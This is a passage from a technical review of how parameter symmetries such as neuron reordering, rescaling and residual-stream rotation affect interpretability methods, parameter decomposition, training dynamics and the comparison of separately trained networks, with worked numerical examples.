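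- The local basis needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks to keep 99.9 per cent accuracy. Across the MLP layer, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two.

The results were better for networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The local basis needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of all five networks. It also found one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions. As a classifier, the direction in the final layer scored 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

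To check this interpretation, the researchers set the value along the direction to the average for the correct category, and one network's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This shows that later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles. The higher accuracy is less surprising, because the intervention gave the network part of the answer.

The method didn't work well on language models. In the layer of GPT-2 small that Bushnaq and colleagues show, the first four directions recorded a token's position in the text, and PCA found very similar directions. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain its medium responses to other text. In both bases, they could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and the local basis did only slightly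 better in some layers. The local basis was more consistently sparse in TinyStories-1M, a model with a million parameters, but they still judged the results for language models negative.

They suspect that language models represent more features than a layer has dimensions, with only a few active at a time (superposition). A basis has at most as many coordinates as the layer has dimensions, so no basis could give each of these features its own coordinate. The result also shows that a description can be almost entirely unaffected by symmetry and still be unreadable.

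### Splitting the weights into parts

Averages over a whole dataset can't detect a weight that is free on some inputs and essential on others. The running example's second neuron is off at x = 0.5, so all its weights are free there, but not at x = 3. Parameter decomposition uses this kind of freedom. It writes the full list of weights as a sum,

θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

and looks for parts of which only a few are needed on any one input. The others should be removable on that input without changing the output.

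Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which trains the parts on three objectives:

- The parts must add up to the original weights, with the squared error as the penalty.
- On each batch of inputs, the method uses derivatives to estimate how much each part affects the output. It keeps a fixed number of the most important parts, which must reproduce the original output by themselves.
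- The parts in use must be simple. A penalty on the singular values of their matrices favours parts that read and write few directions and involve few layers.

They tested APD on small networks where they had an idea of the right answer. One network compresses five inputs into two dimensions with a matrix W, then reconstructs them with the transpose of W and a ReLU. Usually few inputs are active at once. When only one input is active, only its column of W matters much, so each column should be a separate part. APD found these five parts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true columns, but they were about 11 per cent too short. A singular value decomposition of W could find at most two parts, because W has only two rows.

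In another test, a layer of 50 neurons approximated 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. APD found a part for each function even though the functions shared neurons. When Braun and colleagues spread the 50 neurons over two layers, the parts spread over both layers too. Some parts also computed a little of a second function, and this happened more often in the two-layer network.

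### Removing parts in any combination

APD takes a lot of compute because each part is as large as the whole network, and its results are sensitive to the number of parts it keeps. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these parts with subcomponents of the form uv^T, each belonging to a single weight matrix. A subcomponent reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. There can be more subcomponents than dimensions, so the method can handle superposition.

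A small trained network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). The method multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A penalty pushes the importances towards zero. Random scaling is a stronger test than removing all the unneeded subcomponents at once, because two subcomponents with large opposite effects could cancel if both were removed, making both appear unneeded. Scaling them randomly usually breaks this cancellation.

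On the compression task, the columns' directions were correct to three decimal places and their lengths were within 1 per cent. But the new stochastic method and APD gave different results for the 100 functions. APD had split the layer's output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always needed together, which suggests that the matrix is a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of the number of parts to keep.

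Those 50 subcomponents are not unique. If several are always needed together, you can replace them with any other set of the same size that has the same sum. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix is the sum of one subcomponent for each axis, but subcomponents along any other pair of perpendicular directions give the same sum. Only the sum has a definite meaning, so it would be a mistake to interpret the subcomponents in such a set separately.

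In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were needed more than a negligible fraction of the time, and processing a token used 205 on average. Many had a coherent role, such as responding to a particular kind of word.

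They used loss on new text to measure how well the subcomponents reproduced the model. The last column below shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| What remains | Loss | Share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded subcomponents removed | 2.94 | 12% |

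The predictions change much more in the worst case. A 20-step search for a harmful combination gave a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, and a 160-step search gave 25. So the unneeded subcomponents in this decomposition can't be removed in just any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches may not even be desirable, but the failure means that an importance of zero describes the model only approximately.

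*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also uses subcomponents but describes each one as a context-dependent mechanism. Each subcomponent reads v·x, multiplies it by g and writes the result along u, and their outputs should sum to the matrix's output. Matching that output exactly would require reproducing even the parts that no later layer reads, which a method judged only on the network's final output can ignore.

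### Decomposing a rescaled or rotated copy

Bushnaq and colleagues proved how the interaction basis behaves after the network is rescaled or rotated. The answers below for parameter decomposition follow from the published objectives rather than from experiments on transformed copies of a network.

Suppose we decompose a ReLU network, then multiply one neuron's input weights by 10 and divide its output weights by 10. We can rescale the neuron's row in each input subcomponent and its column in each output subcomponent by the same factors. The new subcomponents add up to the new weights and still have the form uv^T. With the same importances, they also give the same outputs as the old ones under every combination of removals. The same argument applies to a rotation of the residual stream or a change of basis inside an attention head. A perfect stochastic decomposition of one network therefore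 gives a perfect decomposition of every network that these symmetries can reach.

The objectives can still rank imperfect decompositions differently. Rotations preserve the sizes of weights and singular values, but rescaling changes them, which also changes APD's simplicity penalty. For example, if a neuron has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, a penalty that adds the square roots of the singular values is 3.1. If the weights are rescaled to 20 and 0.3, the penalty rises to 5.0.

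| Change to the network | Interaction basis | Subcomponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate the residual stream | same, up to signs | directions rotate, importances can stay the same |
| Rescale a ReLU neuron | same, up to signs | sizes change, importances can stay the same |
| Change weights in a direction free on the data | same if it only mixes activations by an invertible matrix | some must change, because their sum has changed |

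The second column assumes that M has no repeated eigenvalues. Even where the best decomposition carries over to the transformed copy, a training run on that copy might find a different one.

Some measurements of the subcomponents are less stable under rescaling than their importances. VPD defines a subcomponent's activation as v·x times the length of u. For a subcomponent of a head's query matrix, multiplying the queries by 10 and dividing the keys by 10 makes this activation ten times larger without affecting the attention scores. Rescaling can also change how a subcomponent appears to be spread across heads. VPD's subcomponents in attention layers typically span several heads, but if we multiply one head's values by 10 and divide its part of the output matrix by 10, a subcomponent of the value matrix appears to lie mostly in that head. We therefore need to include the output matrix when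 comparing a subcomponent's share in each head.

### Where the unused weight goes

If the parts have to add up to the actual weights, weight that does nothing has to go somewhere. An earlier section split the neuron 3 ReLU(2x) into two copies with output weights of 103 and −100, or of 1 and 2. Both pairs of output weights have a decomposition with the same needed part:

| Actual output weights | Needed part | Unneeded part |
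| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| 103, −100 | 1.5, 1.5 | 101.5, −101.5 |

The copies always have equal activations, so the unneeded part contributes nothing on any input. This decomposition removes the misleading −100 from the explanation. But the needed part could also be (3, 0), with the rest of the weight in the unneeded part.

APD's simplicity penalty favours the smallest part that performs the function, which here is (1.5, 1.5). Braun and colleagues write that the parts will in general leave out directions with no activations or no later effect. But which part is smallest depends on how the weights are scaled. If we multiply the first copy's input weight by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the smallest part becomes about (0.30, 0.03). In the original scale that is (2.97, 0.03), which attributes nearly all of the function to the first copy.

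The stochastic method doesn't penalize the size of a subcomponent. Its objectives are met equally well if the needed subcomponent contains the whole of (103, −100), since that also adds up to the weights and gives the right output. A large weight in a needed subcomponent can therefore still be arbitrary, so it's safer to judge the subcomponent by its effect on activations from the data.

VPD also has a leftover for each matrix, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the subcomponents. The method treats the leftover as unneeded on every input and penalizes its size. Unused weight can end up in the leftover, in the 28,940 subcomponents that are almost never needed, or inside needed ones. Leaving out the leftover raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.72, so it isn't purely unused weight.

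Local loss landscape decomposition, which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed in 2025, avoids the problem by not requiring the parts to add up to the weights. It looks for directions in weight space that can reconstruct each input's gradient using only a few directions at a time. The gradient measures how weight changes would alter the difference between the network's output and a reference output. A direction that is free on all the data contributes nothing to these gradients, so no part has to include it. The parts describe which small weight changes would affect the network's output on which inputs, but they don't account for the network's actual weights.

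## Which of the equivalent weight settings training reaches

Which of the equivalent weight settings training reaches depends on the starting weights, on penalties added to the loss, and on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. One could argue that the other settings don't matter in practice, because an interpreter only has to explain the one that training produces. If training always reached the same kind of setting in each orbit, that setting could even serve as a canonical form.

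### What rescaling conserves

Gradient flow is an idealized form of training that takes infinitely small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Moving the weights along a continuous symmetry doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction and the weights move at right angles to the symmetry. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives conservation laws by integrating this condition along the training path.

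Take a ReLU neuron with input weight w, output weight v and no bias. A slight rescaling moves the weights in the direction (w, −v). If ẇ and v̇ are the rates at which training changes the weights, the right-angle condition is

wẇ − vv̇ = 0.

The left side is half the rate of change of w² − v², so this difference stays constant. For a neuron with several connections, the conserved quantity is the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights, according to the survey by Zhao and colleagues.

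Suppose the first neuron of the running example has to learn its slope of 6 by itself, from positive inputs:

| Starting weights w, v | w² − v² | Final weights w, v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2.45, 2.45 |
| 1, 2.45 | −5 | 2, 3 |
| 20, 0.1 | 400 | 20, 0.3 |

All three runs learn the same function, and only the starting weights determine which version of it they reach.

For the queries and keys of an attention head without RoPE, the same argument shows that the matrix W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T is constant. With 64 dimensions per head, this fixes 2,080 of the head's 4,096 free dimensions. The other 2,016 are rotations. The right-angle condition restricts motion along them at each moment but doesn't generally give a conserved quantity, so the final basis depends on the whole path of training as well as its starting point.

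### What real training does to the conserved quantities

Weight decay adds a pull towards zero, −λw for the input weight and −λv for the output weight. The difference w² − v² then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), so given enough time every row of the table would end near 2.45 and 2.45. This is the minimum-norm setting from an earlier section, except that the penalty also slightly reduces the slope.

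Finite steps also change the difference w² − v². If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product wv and η is the learning rate, one step of gradient descent multiplies the difference by exactly 1 − η²g². In the second row of the table, with the loss (wv − 6)² and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step reduces the difference by about 0.5 per cent. With many inputs and outputs, a step can also increase it.

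*Neural Mechanics* (2020) works out how weight decay, momentum, random batches and finite learning rates together break the conservation laws. Its predictions closely matched measurements from VGG-16, an image classifier, trained with ordinary settings on the Tiny ImageNet photographs. For example, when a normalization layer removes the overall scale of a set of weights, gradient flow conserves the length of that weight vector. A gradient step of finite size is at right angles to the vector, so it makes the vector longer. As predicted, these lengths grew steadily without weight decay and changed in a more complicated way with it.

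In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained language models the size of GPT-2 small for 272,687 steps, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003. We estimate that this much decay alone would shrink an initial imbalance by a factor of about 8,000. The rest of the optimizer's update doesn't conserve the imbalance either, so the starting scale probably has little influence on the final one.

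The weight decay penalty is the same for every rotation of the residual stream or of a head's queries and keys, so it can balance a head's matrices but can't determine their basis.

### Whether the conserved quantities explain anything

Bushnaq argues in *PSA*, a forum post, that the conserved quantities of neural networks are "mostly boring". In physics, a conserved quantity such as energy is informative about how a system behaves, and two balls of gas with different energies behave differently. But two networks that differ only in w² − v² compute the same function, so this quantity only records a position along a direction in which the loss is flat. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) describes this relationship mathematically. Applying a symmetry changes the value of the conserved quantity, so these values can serve as coordinates for the flat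 directions.

Several replies to the post tried to find more information in the conserved quantities. One pointed out that a network can gain or lose symmetries during training, when a neuron dies, stays on for all inputs, or has a fold that is no longer needed between two neighbouring straight pieces. Bushnaq had already allowed for such cases. The corresponding quantity is conserved only while the network stays in the region where the symmetry holds, and he expected it to be no more informative than the one for rescaling. Another reply raised the drift caused by finite training steps, which the post had excluded by assuming infinitely small steps.

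A third, stronger objection is that rescaling preserves the function but changes the gradients, so it affects what the network learns next. The commenter reported that choosing the scales that made the total gradient smallest sped up learning and allowed networks of more than 100 layers to train without residual connections. This is an anecdote without published data, and the commenter added that normalization layers seem to have the same effect. But the mechanism is easy to check. Under gradient flow, the product wv of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights changes at the rate −g(w² + v²), where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to wv. A neuron with weights of 20 and 0.05 has the same initial slope as one with weights of 1 and 1, but its sum of squares is about 400 instead of 2, so it learns about 200 times faster. If either neuron could fit the data, the faster one will account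 for most of the fit, so two networks that start with the same function can end with different ones.

So Bushnaq's argument holds for a finished network, where w² − v² is irrelevant to how the network computes its outputs. But explaining why training arrived at the function the network computes may still require knowing w² − v².

### Axes that the optimizer prefers

Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes in the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm and no separate gains. If you rotate the initial weights, every later step rotates with them, and training ends at a copy of the same network rotated the same way. Standard random initialization makes all rotations about equally likely, so the final basis is random.

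Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient, which tends to make all the steps similar in size. In the extreme case, only the sign of each weight's gradient matters, so a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step along (1, 1). Measured along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.8, −1.4), which produces a step of (1, −1) in those axes, or (1.4, 0) in the original ones. The direction of the step depends on the axes, so Adam can favour some directions even when the architecture treats them all alike.

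In 2023 Elhage, Lasenby and Olah proposed this as the likely reason why a few coordinates of the residual stream take unusually large values in trained transformers, after other explanations, such as the normalization layers, had failed. If Adam determined the axes completely, two training runs should match once we reorder the coordinates of one stream and flip some of their signs, since Adam treats all such changes alike. The comparisons of trained transformers below contradict this prediction. A few coordinates can still be special even if most of the basis is arbitrary.

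### Removing the freedom on purpose

A designer can also build a network that has fewer equivalent settings. One of the two methods Lim and colleagues tried fixes a few randomly chosen weights of every neuron at constants that training can't change, with a different pattern for each neuron. Suppose the first neuron's weight from input a is fixed at 1.3 and the second neuron's weight from input b is fixed at −0.7. Swapping the neurons would put a trained number where the architecture requires 1.3, and rescaling the first neuron would change the 1.3. The constants had to be much larger than ordinary weights for this to work well. With 1,000 inputs, trained weights are typically around 0.03, while the constants had a standard deviation of about 1.

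The other way replaces the nonlinearity with

σ(x) = sigmoid(Fx) ⊙ x,

where F is a fixed random matrix and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each neuron's output now depends on a different mixture of all the others, so the neurons can't change places. Lim and colleagues prove that this nonlinearity rules out reordering and rescaling. For fixed weights they prove only that reordering is impossible, and they expect the same of rescaling.

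They then trained pairs of networks that shared the same constants to classify digits, photographs or the nodes of a citation network, and averaged the weights of each pair. With fixed weights, the averaged networks performed better than averages of ordinary networks whose neurons had first been matched by an algorithm. The new nonlinearity helped less. Comparing neuron 17 across two runs makes more sense in networks with fixed weights, because its fixed connections identify it in both. Neither change removes directions in weight space that are free only on the data, since a neuron can still be off for every input in the data.

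Forcing most weights to zero restricts the basis more indirectly. Rotating the residual stream of such a network would make nearly all the zero weights nonzero, whereas reordering its coordinates would only move the zeros. Each weight in an MLP layer connects a neuron to one coordinate of the stream. Training selects that coordinate in a sparse transformer, but in an ordinary dense one it is largely arbitrary, which is one reason to expect individual weights there to be uninterpretable.

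The experiment by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim described earlier fits that expectation. Their test deletes a weight, then restores it only where a short rule predicts that it matters. The weight passes if this recovers at least 75 per cent of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovers no more than 25 per cent. The pass rates given earlier required a rule to work reliably on ten samples of fresh text. On the text used to write the rules, 37 per cent of the weights passed in the sparser of the two sparse models, and 12 per cent in Pythia-70m. On a single fresh sample, the rates fell to 35 and 5 per cent, so more than half of the Pythia-70m weights that had seemed readable did so only because of the text used to write their rules. Among the weights with the largest effects on predictions, about a quarter passed the strictest test in the sparse models, while the dense models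 had hardly any weights with effects that large. Sparse training therefore also concentrates the computation in fewer weights, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of choosing a basis.

Training can also make a network use a randomly chosen basis. Oskin added a loss term that penalized correlations between the early layers' activations along prescribed axes. The resulting models used those axes and did as well on language tests as models trained without the term.

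### Averaging networks to compare them

If two training runs reach different members of the same orbit, a symmetry should turn one network into the other. Two runs rarely learn exactly the same function, so researchers usually run a weaker test. They align the networks as closely as they can and check whether the weight settings between them also perform well.

Let L be the loss, and let θ_A and θ_B be the two weight settings. The loss barrier is the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

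L(tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B) − [tL(θ_A) + (1 − t)L(θ_B)].

The loss barrier between two networks measures how far the loss on the straight line between them rises above a weighted average of their own losses. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, where a mode is a solution that training finds.

Networks with identical functions can have a large barrier between them. Averaging the running example with a copy whose two neurons are swapped gives both neurons an input weight of 1.5, a bias of −0.5 and an output weight of 2. The result is 4 ReLU(1.5x − 0.5), which equals 10 at x = 2, where both originals equal 13. Averaging with a rescaled copy also changes the function. For example, averaging the weights 2 and 3 with the equivalent 20 and 0.3 gives 11 and 1.65, which raises the slope from 6 to about 18.

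The settings with wv = 6 form a curve. The loss is constant along this curve, but a straight line between two of its points leaves the curve, and the loss rises. Where the curve bends only slightly, the line stays close enough to it for the loss to remain low. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* uses the curvature of the minimum to derive conditions under which linear connectivity approximately holds.

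Weight matching looks for the symmetry that brings the two networks closest together before averaging. For one hidden layer, the algorithm measures the difference between each neuron in the first network and each neuron in the second, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total difference. This is the linear assignment problem, which computers solve quickly. In a deep network, the best neuron order for one layer depends on the orders chosen for the neighbouring layers, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time and may miss the best combination.

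In 2021 Entezari and co-workers conjectured that the networks found by ordinary training are generally linearly connected once their neurons are suitably reordered. Git Re-Basin, published by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa in 2022, introduced weight matching in this form and two other methods, one that pairs neurons by their activations and one that adjusts the order to reduce the loss of the averaged network. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Git Re-Basin reduced the barrier to zero for ResNet image classifiers modified to use LayerNorm, and later work extended the result to the more common batch normalization.

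Two networks can have a barrier of zero between them and still compute different functions. If they have identical hidden neurons but different output weights, averaging the output weights averages the outputs. The squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors, so the networks are linearly connected however much their functions differ. Zhao and colleagues note that low-loss paths between trained networks may also have sources other than symmetry.

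### Transformers before and after alignment

Reordering is not enough for transformers, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* also allows one rotation of the whole residual stream. Its experiments used six-layer image transformers and six-layer GPT-2-style language models, all trained from separate random starts. "Learned matching" in the table starts from the weight-matching result and adjusts the symmetries to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint.

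| Alignment | Barrier, CIFAR-10 | Barrier, CIFAR-100 | Barrier, small GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching hardly changed the order of the heads and neurons that weight matching had found. Most of its improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. Although a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 degrees of freedom, these adjustments don't change either network's function, so the low barriers reflect a real property of the two solutions.

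The models were all trained with Adam. If Adam had given them the same axes in different orders, reordering the stream should have worked about as well as rotating it, but it clearly did not. This comparison alone doesn't rule out that Adam fixes the axes, because the reordering did not include sign flips.

Whether the result extends to large models is uncertain. Tran and colleagues could not remove the barrier between whole transformers trained on large datasets. They suggest that the loss landscape becomes too complex at that scale for straight low-loss paths to exist, but note that their failure to find one doesn't prove this. Nobody has a complete list of a deep model's symmetries, and even with one, there would generally be no way to certify that an algorithm had found the best alignment. A failed search is therefore not enough by itself to establish that two networks differ by more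 than a symmetry.

### Activations that align and weights that do not

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the residual streams that separately trained transformers produce on the same text. McCann claims that training runs learn the same function in bases that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The comparison covers nine runs of Pythia-70m and several runs of a two-layer model with about 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match.

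To test the claim, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from one run of Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The autoencoder reconstructed another run's activations worse than predicting their average would, at every site from the third layer on. McCann then used one batch of text to fit a single rotation between the two runs' activations. Once McCann rotated the second run's activations, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of their variance.

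A reconstruction that good mainly requires the right covariance. In the small model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the original activations scored 94 to 98 per cent. A stricter check is whether each feature responds to the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so the rotation leaves much of the difference between the runs unexplained.

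McCann's evidence that the rotation is random also varies in strength. The rotation's distance from the identity matrix, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, was 31.99, and theory predicts 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. But a random reordering of the coordinates would typically give 31.97, and its eigenvalues would also be spread almost evenly around the unit circle, which is the other property McCann tested. The distance to the nearest reordering is more informative, because it was 29.6, while a random reordering with random sign flips would give about 23. This supports the conclusion that Adam hadn't fixed most of the axes in Pythia-70m.

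Another result is hard to reconcile with the main claim. McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each run and reports that the features of different runs matched with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, without rotation. If the bases differed by a random rotation, even the closest of 4,096 features should typically have a similarity below 0.2. The autoencoders could have started from the same random directions and barely moved during training, but that is a guess. Until someone explains the high similarity, there is reason to be cautious about the exact numbers.

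The weights matched much less well than the activations. McCann compared four pairs of the small bracket models, all of which shared the same fixed input and output weights. After a search over reorderings, rescalings and rotations, the worst-matched matrix in each pair had a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30 per weight, whereas the preprint had set 0.001 as the standard for a match. Two of the eight heads in the reference model had almost no effect on its outputs, and their weights differed freely between runs. A distance between weights counts these heads as much as the others, so part of the mismatch comes from degenerate directions and is not evidence of a different computation.

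The search may also have missed better alignments. McCann tried to match weights and activations together, and reports that adding the activation error to the objective made both errors worse. The preprint concludes from this that no further search would align the weights. However, the true minimum of a positively weighted sum of two errors can't be worse on both than the minimum for one of them alone, so the optimization must not have reached the true minimum.

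Removing components gives better evidence that the runs differ by more than symmetry. McCann replaced the output of each head and each MLP layer with its average and measured how much the loss rose. Networks related by a symmetry would give identical results once their heads were paired correctly. In the aligned pairs, the effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the networks' outputs were almost the same. Some heads may have been paired wrongly. If not, these networks divide the work differently among their parts (see the next section).

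Oskin's results suggest the same. Oskin aligned two of the models, trained from different seeds, by the directions their final matrices use to score tokens. If the models had differed only by a rotation of the stream, this would have aligned everything else in the stream too. But the directions that represented concepts in the earlier layers remained about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. This was a single pair of models, and Oskin warns that angles near 90 degrees are easy to overinterpret in so many dimensions. Oskin calls the choice of these directions a "free gauge" because models with different choices perform equally well. Unlike a parameter symmetry, this freedom allows the models to compute different functions.

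## Whether a network has one weight-level explanation

A sceptic could turn the freedom described so far into a general argument against weight-level explanations:

1. An explanation of a network should depend only on what the network computes.
2. Equivalent weight settings compute the same thing.
3. Weight-level explanations differ between equivalent settings.

If all three premises hold, weight-level explanations describe accidents, such as which of the equivalent settings training happened to reach. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a version of this argument in *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a page of his online notebooks. Suppose unit 37 of a network represents somebody's grandmother. If no single unit represents her in some equivalent networks, then the fact that one unit does in this network is "luck-of-the-draw, or rather luck-of-the-optimizer-initialization".

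Shalizi's argument depends on neural networks having something like the rotation problem of factor analysis, a statistical method in which rotated sets of hidden variables fit the data equally well. The residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm has this problem, so the argument applies to coordinate 37 of the stream. It doesn't apply as it stands to neuron 37 of an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity prevents neurons from mixing. Every weight setting that the known symmetries can reach contains a neuron that switches on for the same inputs as neuron 37.

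### Claims that all equivalent settings share

Premise 3 is false for claims stated in invariants. "This head copies tokens" depends on W_O W_V, and "the slope rises by 6 at x = 0" depends on the product of two weights, so both claims hold throughout the orbit. Shalizi allows for this, noting that the most anyone can identify from a network's behaviour is the class of equivalent settings. He also suggests looking for a canonical form that gives similar classes similar representatives, but as we saw, no rule for ordering neurons can do this everywhere.

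Premise 3 remains true for two kinds of claim. The first is about single numbers, such as an entry of W_V. The second is about differences between networks that compute the same function but can't be turned into each other by reordering, rescaling or rotation, such as the two networks for a ramp. The sceptic needs premise 1 to dismiss such a difference as an accident.

### Explaining a function or an implementation

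Two programs can sort every list correctly, one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items and the other by splitting the list and merging the sorted halves. Explanations of how they sort should therefore differ. A weight-level explanation also describes how a network computes its outputs, so premise 1 rules out what such an explanation is supposed to provide. The sceptic can reply that a difference in implementation needs explaining only if it has some effect. But networks with the same function do respond differently when something changes them.

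Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out for noise in networks that compute W₂W₁x, with no nonlinearity. Such a network has so much freedom that they could arrange its hidden activations for a set of items into the shape of an elephant without changing any output on the training data. Adding random noise to the inputs raises the average loss by an amount that depends only on the product W₂W₁, so networks with the same function suffer equally. With suitably scaled noise in the weights, the increase depends instead on

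‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where the columns of X are the inputs. This sum differs between networks with the same function.

In the running example, 3 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 1), the first neuron has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3. On positive inputs whose squares average 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both weights raises the mean squared error by about 0.13. If we rescale the weights to 20 and 0.3 without changing the network's function, the same noise raises the error by about 4.

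Rescaling also affects pruning and fine-tuning. Removing the smallest output weight lowers f(2) from 13 to 12 in the original network, but from 13 to 1 in the rescaled one. By the earlier formula for learning speed, gradient descent with small steps would initially change the slope of 6 about 31 times as fast in the rescaled network as in the original.

Braun, Grant and Saxe found a similar pattern in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on the MNIST digits. They rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added neurons with no output, none of which changes the function the network computes. As noise was added to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy sooner than the originals. Duplication did the least harm, because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

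Deleting a neuron has the same effect before and after rescaling, but it can distinguish networks that no such symmetry connects. Take the two networks for the ramp, and delete the neuron that switches at x = 0 from each:

| Network | Output at −1 | Output at 2 | At −1 after deletion | At 2 after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

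The deletion damages the output for large inputs in one network and for small inputs in the other. The function they share isn't enough to predict which inputs will be affected in each network.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more elaborate example. Its networks take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, so one picture shows a network's entire behaviour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues converted this network to a standard layered form, then trained another with the same architecture from random weights to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

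Each hidden neuron's activation also forms a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden layers are a patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output. Varying one weight in the bred network might open the mouth or make the skull wink, while varying one in the trained network distorts the image without preserving its symmetry. The published examples were chosen to show both networks at their best, but the full set is available.

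Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might contain the same features in a rotated basis by moving the weights in random directions, which don't depend on a choice of axes. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the trained one didn't. A symmetry is also unlikely to account for the difference because the networks' nonlinearities, which include sine and Gaussian functions, don't allow neurons to be rescaled or mixed.

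They argue that such a patchwork would make a network worse at learning new things, but varying the weights doesn't test this. Their evidence from language models is weaker. They report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Because the outputs differ, this doesn't show that different mechanisms can compute the same function. The skull networks do support that narrower claim, for small networks whose outputs match as closely as training could make them.

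### A new description or a new mechanism

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the skull case in terms of symmetry. If networks count as equivalent whenever their outputs agree, the class of equivalent networks is large. If they must also respond alike to interventions, the class is smaller. The skull networks are equivalent by the first definition but not by the second.

This suggests a test for whether two networks differ in mechanism or only in description. They differ only in description if every intervention on one has a counterpart on the other with the same effect on every input. A symmetry supplies these counterparts. If it replaces the activations h with Ah, then setting the activations to v in the original corresponds to setting them to Av in the copy. The networks for the ramp fail the test when we match neurons by where they switch, and no other matching makes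 the deletions agree.

The translation is necessary because an instruction such as "delete the first coordinate" can have different effects in two equivalent networks. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4) and a later layer reads it with weights (1, 0), which gives 3. Deleting the first coordinate changes the result to 0. Rotating both the stream and the weights by 45 degrees makes the stream about (−0.71, 4.95) and the weights about (0.71, 0.71). The result is still 3, but deleting the first coordinate now gives 3.5. The equivalent of the original deletion is to remove the stream's component along (0.71, 0.71), the rotated direction of the original first axis.

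The table shows which instructions still work unchanged when a transformer's weights are replaced with equivalent ones. It assumes ReLU neurons and RMSNorm, with the RMSNorm gains folded into the adjacent weights. If the replacement only reorders parts of the network, updating an instruction only requires tracking where each part moved.

| Instruction | Same effect after rescaling a neuron? | Same effect after rotating the stream? |
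| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete an MLP neuron | yes | yes |
| Give a neuron its activation from another input | yes | yes |
| Add 1 to a neuron's activation | no | yes |
| Delete a coordinate of the residual stream | yes | no |
| Set one of a neuron's input weights to zero | yes | no |
| Remove the smallest weights | no | no |
| Add equal random noise to all weights | no | yes, on average |
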